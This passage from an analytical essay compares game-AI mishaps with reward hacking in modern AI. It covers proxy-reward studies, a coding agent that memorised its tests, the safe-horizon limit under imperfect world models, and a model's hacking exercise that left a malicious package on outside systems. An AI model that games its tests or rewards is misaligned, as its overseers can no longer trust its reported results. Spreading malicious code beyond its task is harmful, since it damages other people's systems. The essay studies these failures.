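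Studies that count successes as well as failures are more useful here. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and others wrote proxy rewards for several environments and trained agents on them. The agents hacked the rewards in five of the nine settings. The researchers built the proxies to see whether agents would hack them, so this is not an estimate of how often hacking occurs in ordinary work. The tests of language models by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues have a similar limitation. Selection is a good reason to distrust any claim about the frequency of these failures, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they are real, because researchers can now produce them on purpose.

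A second objection is that most game characters barely optimise anything. Dmitriy Iassenev told Champandard and Kumar that the implementation of A-Life in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.* was "quite simple", although a colleague remembered its characters as smarter than the average person. A developer interviewed about the game's prequel, *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Clear Sky*, called the same system "way too complex" and said the studio had to disable a lot of it. Both could be right, since simple rules applied to hundreds of characters can be very hard to control. But that lesson applies to complicated software in general, whether or not anyone calls it AI.

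SlashGear's *Why Oblivion's NPC Rampage Matters For The Future Of AI Development* infers too much from the game. It suggests treating Oblivion as "a small-scale test study" of what happens when people give an AI a goal and "strip away moral boundaries". It then connects the result with Elon Musk's warnings, many of which concern military uses of AI.

Bethesda's characters stole only if their responsibility setting permitted it, and Bethesda hadn't removed any boundaries. They killed because killing was one of the listed ways to get food, not because they had learned that violence works or had weighed a victim's life against a goal. As a test, the game also lacked a comparison group and a record of how often anyone died. The better-sourced stories support the more modest conclusion that settings that look harmless one at a time can combine badly, and that designers may not notice until they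 run the whole town.

The cases with strong optimisers are better evidence about modern AI. In CoastRunners and GT Sophy, as with the coding agent that memorised its tests, a measure that had seemed adequate failed once something searched hard for ways to raise it. Skalse and colleagues describe two studies in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but as training continued, the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A weak optimiser might never reach that collapse, so a goal that has worked for years in a game with simple characters may be unsafe to give to a more capable system. A test early in training can also be falsely reassuring, because the collapse may come later.

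The third objection is that games are closed worlds. Their designers can inspect every variable, restart after a disaster and send out a repair. Frontier's *NPC AI, Engineers and Bi-Weave Shields*, for example, promised players changes to the enemies' ships that same day. Designers can even alter the world to suit the AI, as the designer of Rise of Nations did by letting soldiers turn into boats. Nobody has this much control when a model works on other people's computers. Restarting Claude Mythos 5's hacking exercise would not have removed its malicious package from the outside systems that had installed it.

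Developers often have to train or test general-purpose systems in a model of the world, and the model can be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result about proxies to cases where the reward is correct but the model of what happens after each action is not. Unless the model and the real world rank all policies identically, or one of them ranks all policies equally, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Unlike in the proxy result, restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a way to avoid this.

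The paper does find a safe distance to plan ahead, provided that designers can tolerate small errors. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that they will accept a wrong ranking unless the model and the world both consider it a mistake worth more than 1. Let δ be the largest error in the probability of anything the model predicts for the next step. The safe horizon is then

1 + 1/√δ

steps. With an error of 1 percent, that is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.01 percent, it is 101 steps, so a model that is a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead. For comparison, GT Sophy's discounting of future reward corresponds to a horizon of about 96 steps, or just under ten seconds of driving. The formula covers the worst case, and many models that fall short of it will work well enough. It still suggests why an agent that plans over days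 can't rely on a simulation that is merely very good.

Unintended strategies are far easier to fix in games, as the closed-world objection holds, but a closed world does not ensure that designers will prevent them. Sony AI's engineers could record every collision and rerun any race, yet they did not foresee what their own rules would reward. People who direct an AI system in an office or on the internet can see less of what it does.

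Developers of language models have an advantage that game designers lacked, because their models have read a great deal about what people expect. The CoastRunners agent had no way of knowing that people expect a boat to finish a race, and nobody could have told it. In several experiments, giving language models clear instructions or explaining the reasons for a rule reduced specification gaming or other misbehaviour. The remaining shortcuts are harder to attribute to ignorance, since the models that take them can often describe what their users wanted.
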